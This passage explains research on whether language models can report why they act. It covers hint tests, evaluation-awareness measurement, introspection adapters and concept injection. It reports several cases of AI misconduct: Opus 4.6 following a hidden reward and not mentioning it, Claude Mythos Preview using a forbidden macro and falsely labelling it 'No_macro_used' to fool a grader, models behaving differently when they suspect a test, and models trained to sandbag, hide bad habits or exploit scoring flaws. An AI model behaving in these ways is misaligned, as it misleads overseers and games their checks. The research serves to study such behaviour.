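Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an experiment similar to a hint test, in which they offered Claude Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers. Without the reward, the model always gave an odd number, as the user had asked. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The behaviour was fragile, but comparing the two prompts is enough to show that the reward caused it. Texts from the researchers' natural language autoencoder also indicated that the model represented which numbers earned a reward and that the prompt might be a test.

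They report a more troubling case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. The model had to complete a task without macros, which are stored sequences of commands, but it used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. Anyone who reads the script can see that this label is false. The evidence about motive is weaker because it comes from the autoencoder, whose texts described the label as a way to mislead a grader, and not from anything the model wrote.

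Developers also want to know when a model suspects that someone is testing it, because it may then behave better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations and applied the autoencoder to 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a response as aware if the autoencoder's text for any token referred to a test. On ten of the evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

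A rule that needs only one token out of 50 can easily produce false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one text in 1,000, it would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰,

or about 5 per cent, of responses by mistake. The researchers therefore applied the same measure to ordinary use. It flagged two of 50 conversations with Anthropic's coding agent, and both turned out to be about designing tests.

No one can look up what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether their measure rose and fell when it should. It was generally higher on tests than in ordinary use. It rose on all six evaluations they tried when they added an activation pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same each time, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

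Someone could check a single unmarked thermometer in a similar way, by making sure that it reads higher in boiling water than in ice. The check doesn't provide a scale in degrees, and a result of 20 per cent likewise doesn't mean that the model was 20 per cent sure it was being tested. In the blackmail test, the measure even found less awareness than the model wrote down, apparently because 50 tokens can miss a short passage in a long response.

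The researchers could instead have asked the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. But it might then have put together clues it had not considered at the time, and it might not have answered honestly.

### Describing habits learned in training

Models can be better at describing a general habit than at explaining a single answer. *Tell Me About Yourself*, a 2025 study led by Jan Betley, fine-tuned models to make risky choices or write insecure code. The models could then describe these tendencies, although no training example had named them.

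In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments with open models. They asked short questions, such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. The model trained on risky choices described itself correctly every time, and the one trained on insecure code did so 85 per cent of the time. Adding a single steering vector to the activations had almost the same effect as the training. This suggests that training could strengthen a general association with risk, leading the model both to choose risky options and to answer "risk" when asked, without needing to examine its own choices.

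A one-word answer is also easy to get right. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 imaginary people, each of whom chose between options with five attributes. Each person picked the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where each x is the value of an attribute and each w is a random weight between −100 and 100. For instance, a character called Macbeth might give ceiling height a weight of 60 and floor space −40, and so tend to prefer small flats with high ceilings. The training examples contained the choices but not the weights.

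Plunkett and colleagues inferred the weights the models were using from their new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations to state those weights. The stated and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Guesses from the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like can't explain the result.

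A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 per cent of the variation unexplained. Further training on the true weights of half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. It also improved the models' reports about choices the researchers had not trained them to make. Learning the preferences may also have taught the models to state them, so Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect.

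Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on to a model's weights that makes the model describe its own unusual habits. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had trained to behave badly in some way and not to admit it. With the add-on, 50 of them described their behaviour correctly at least some of the time. Two models that deliberately underperformed reported doing so in 33 per cent of responses, but comparable models that did not underperform also falsely reported it in 16 per cent.

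They also tested the add-on with a Llama model. Like the Haiku model that recommended chocolate for soup, it had learned to exploit supposed flaws in scoring programs. The Llama model reported 16 of 52 such habits with the add-on and two without it, but it never mentioned the reason they had in common, which was to get higher scores.

### Can a model notice a change in its own activations?

Lindsey tested whether a model has access to its activations at a particular moment by adding patterns for specific concepts to them. The pattern for "bread", for example, came from recording the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one, adding a pattern in some of the trials.

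With the injection at the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 detected it and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept's name, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injected patterns also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

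Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking the model for a reason. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, as a genuine report should. But the second answer was wrong, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

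In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B detected 54 per cent of injections, but it correctly named at most 14 per cent of the concepts at any layer. "Apple" made up three-quarters of its wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

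Some of the detections are doubtful too. At one setting, an injection also led Qwen to report in 29 per cent of cases that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection is real.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. The models couldn't tell the two cases apart even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. They seem to detect something, but their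 reports aren't reliable evidence of an injection. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better.

A model's denial is weak evidence as well. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that a Qwen model almost always denied that anything had been injected. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that suppressing an activation pattern linked to refusals raised detection in Google's Gemma 3 from 11 to 64 per cent, though false alarms rose from zero to 7 per cent. The researchers suspect that training teaches models to deny having thoughts.

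Training also seems to create the ability to detect injections. Gemma's base model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one had occurred. In Olmo 3.1, a later version of Olmo 3, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with an influential account of human self-knowledge. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe why they did something, so they offer a reason that seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but no one gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outside observers tended to suggest the same reasons as the people who had made a choice, as if those people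 had no special information about themselves.

The hint experiments closely resemble the stocking study, and researchers now use a version of the observer test on models. In one experiment that seemed to show introspection, models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input predicted the labels just as well. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained do pass the test, because the untrained versions, which serve as the observers, guess badly.

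People are sometimes right about themselves, too. Plunkett and colleagues cite a study in which the weights people said they gave to different attributes correlated at about 0.8 with the weights they actually used.

The comparison between models and people is imperfect in other ways. People guess at their own reasons using ideas about how people think. A model that borrows those ideas is applying them to a different kind of system, so it may say it carried the 1 when it didn't. A model's written reasoning also comes before its answer and can affect it, whereas the shoppers explained a choice they had already made. Researchers can also insert a known concept into a model, which lets them check its reports far more directly than a person's.

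### Treating the answer as a hypothesis

Suppose the employer asks her model why an applicant ranked low. It blames a lack of recent experience and doesn't mention the two-year gap in the CV. Before asking, she thought it equally likely that the gap had mattered or not. Suppose also that the model never blames a gap that played no part. If it mentions real influences only 25 per cent of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, the probability that the gap mattered is now

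(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43.

She has learned very little from the model's failure to mention an influence. If its explanations included real influences 90 per cent of the time, the probability that this one affected the answer would fall to 9 per cent, but she has no easy way to know which rate applies to her question.

The reason the model did give is more useful, because she can test it. She can add recent experience to the CV without closing the gap, for example by listing part-time accounting work from before it, and rerun the ranking several times. If the applicant's place doesn't improve, the model's explanation was probably wrong or incomplete. She should also test the gap, even though the model never mentioned it. Asking for an explanation 16 times instead of once may give her other reasons to test, since one explanation can include an influence that another leaves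 out.
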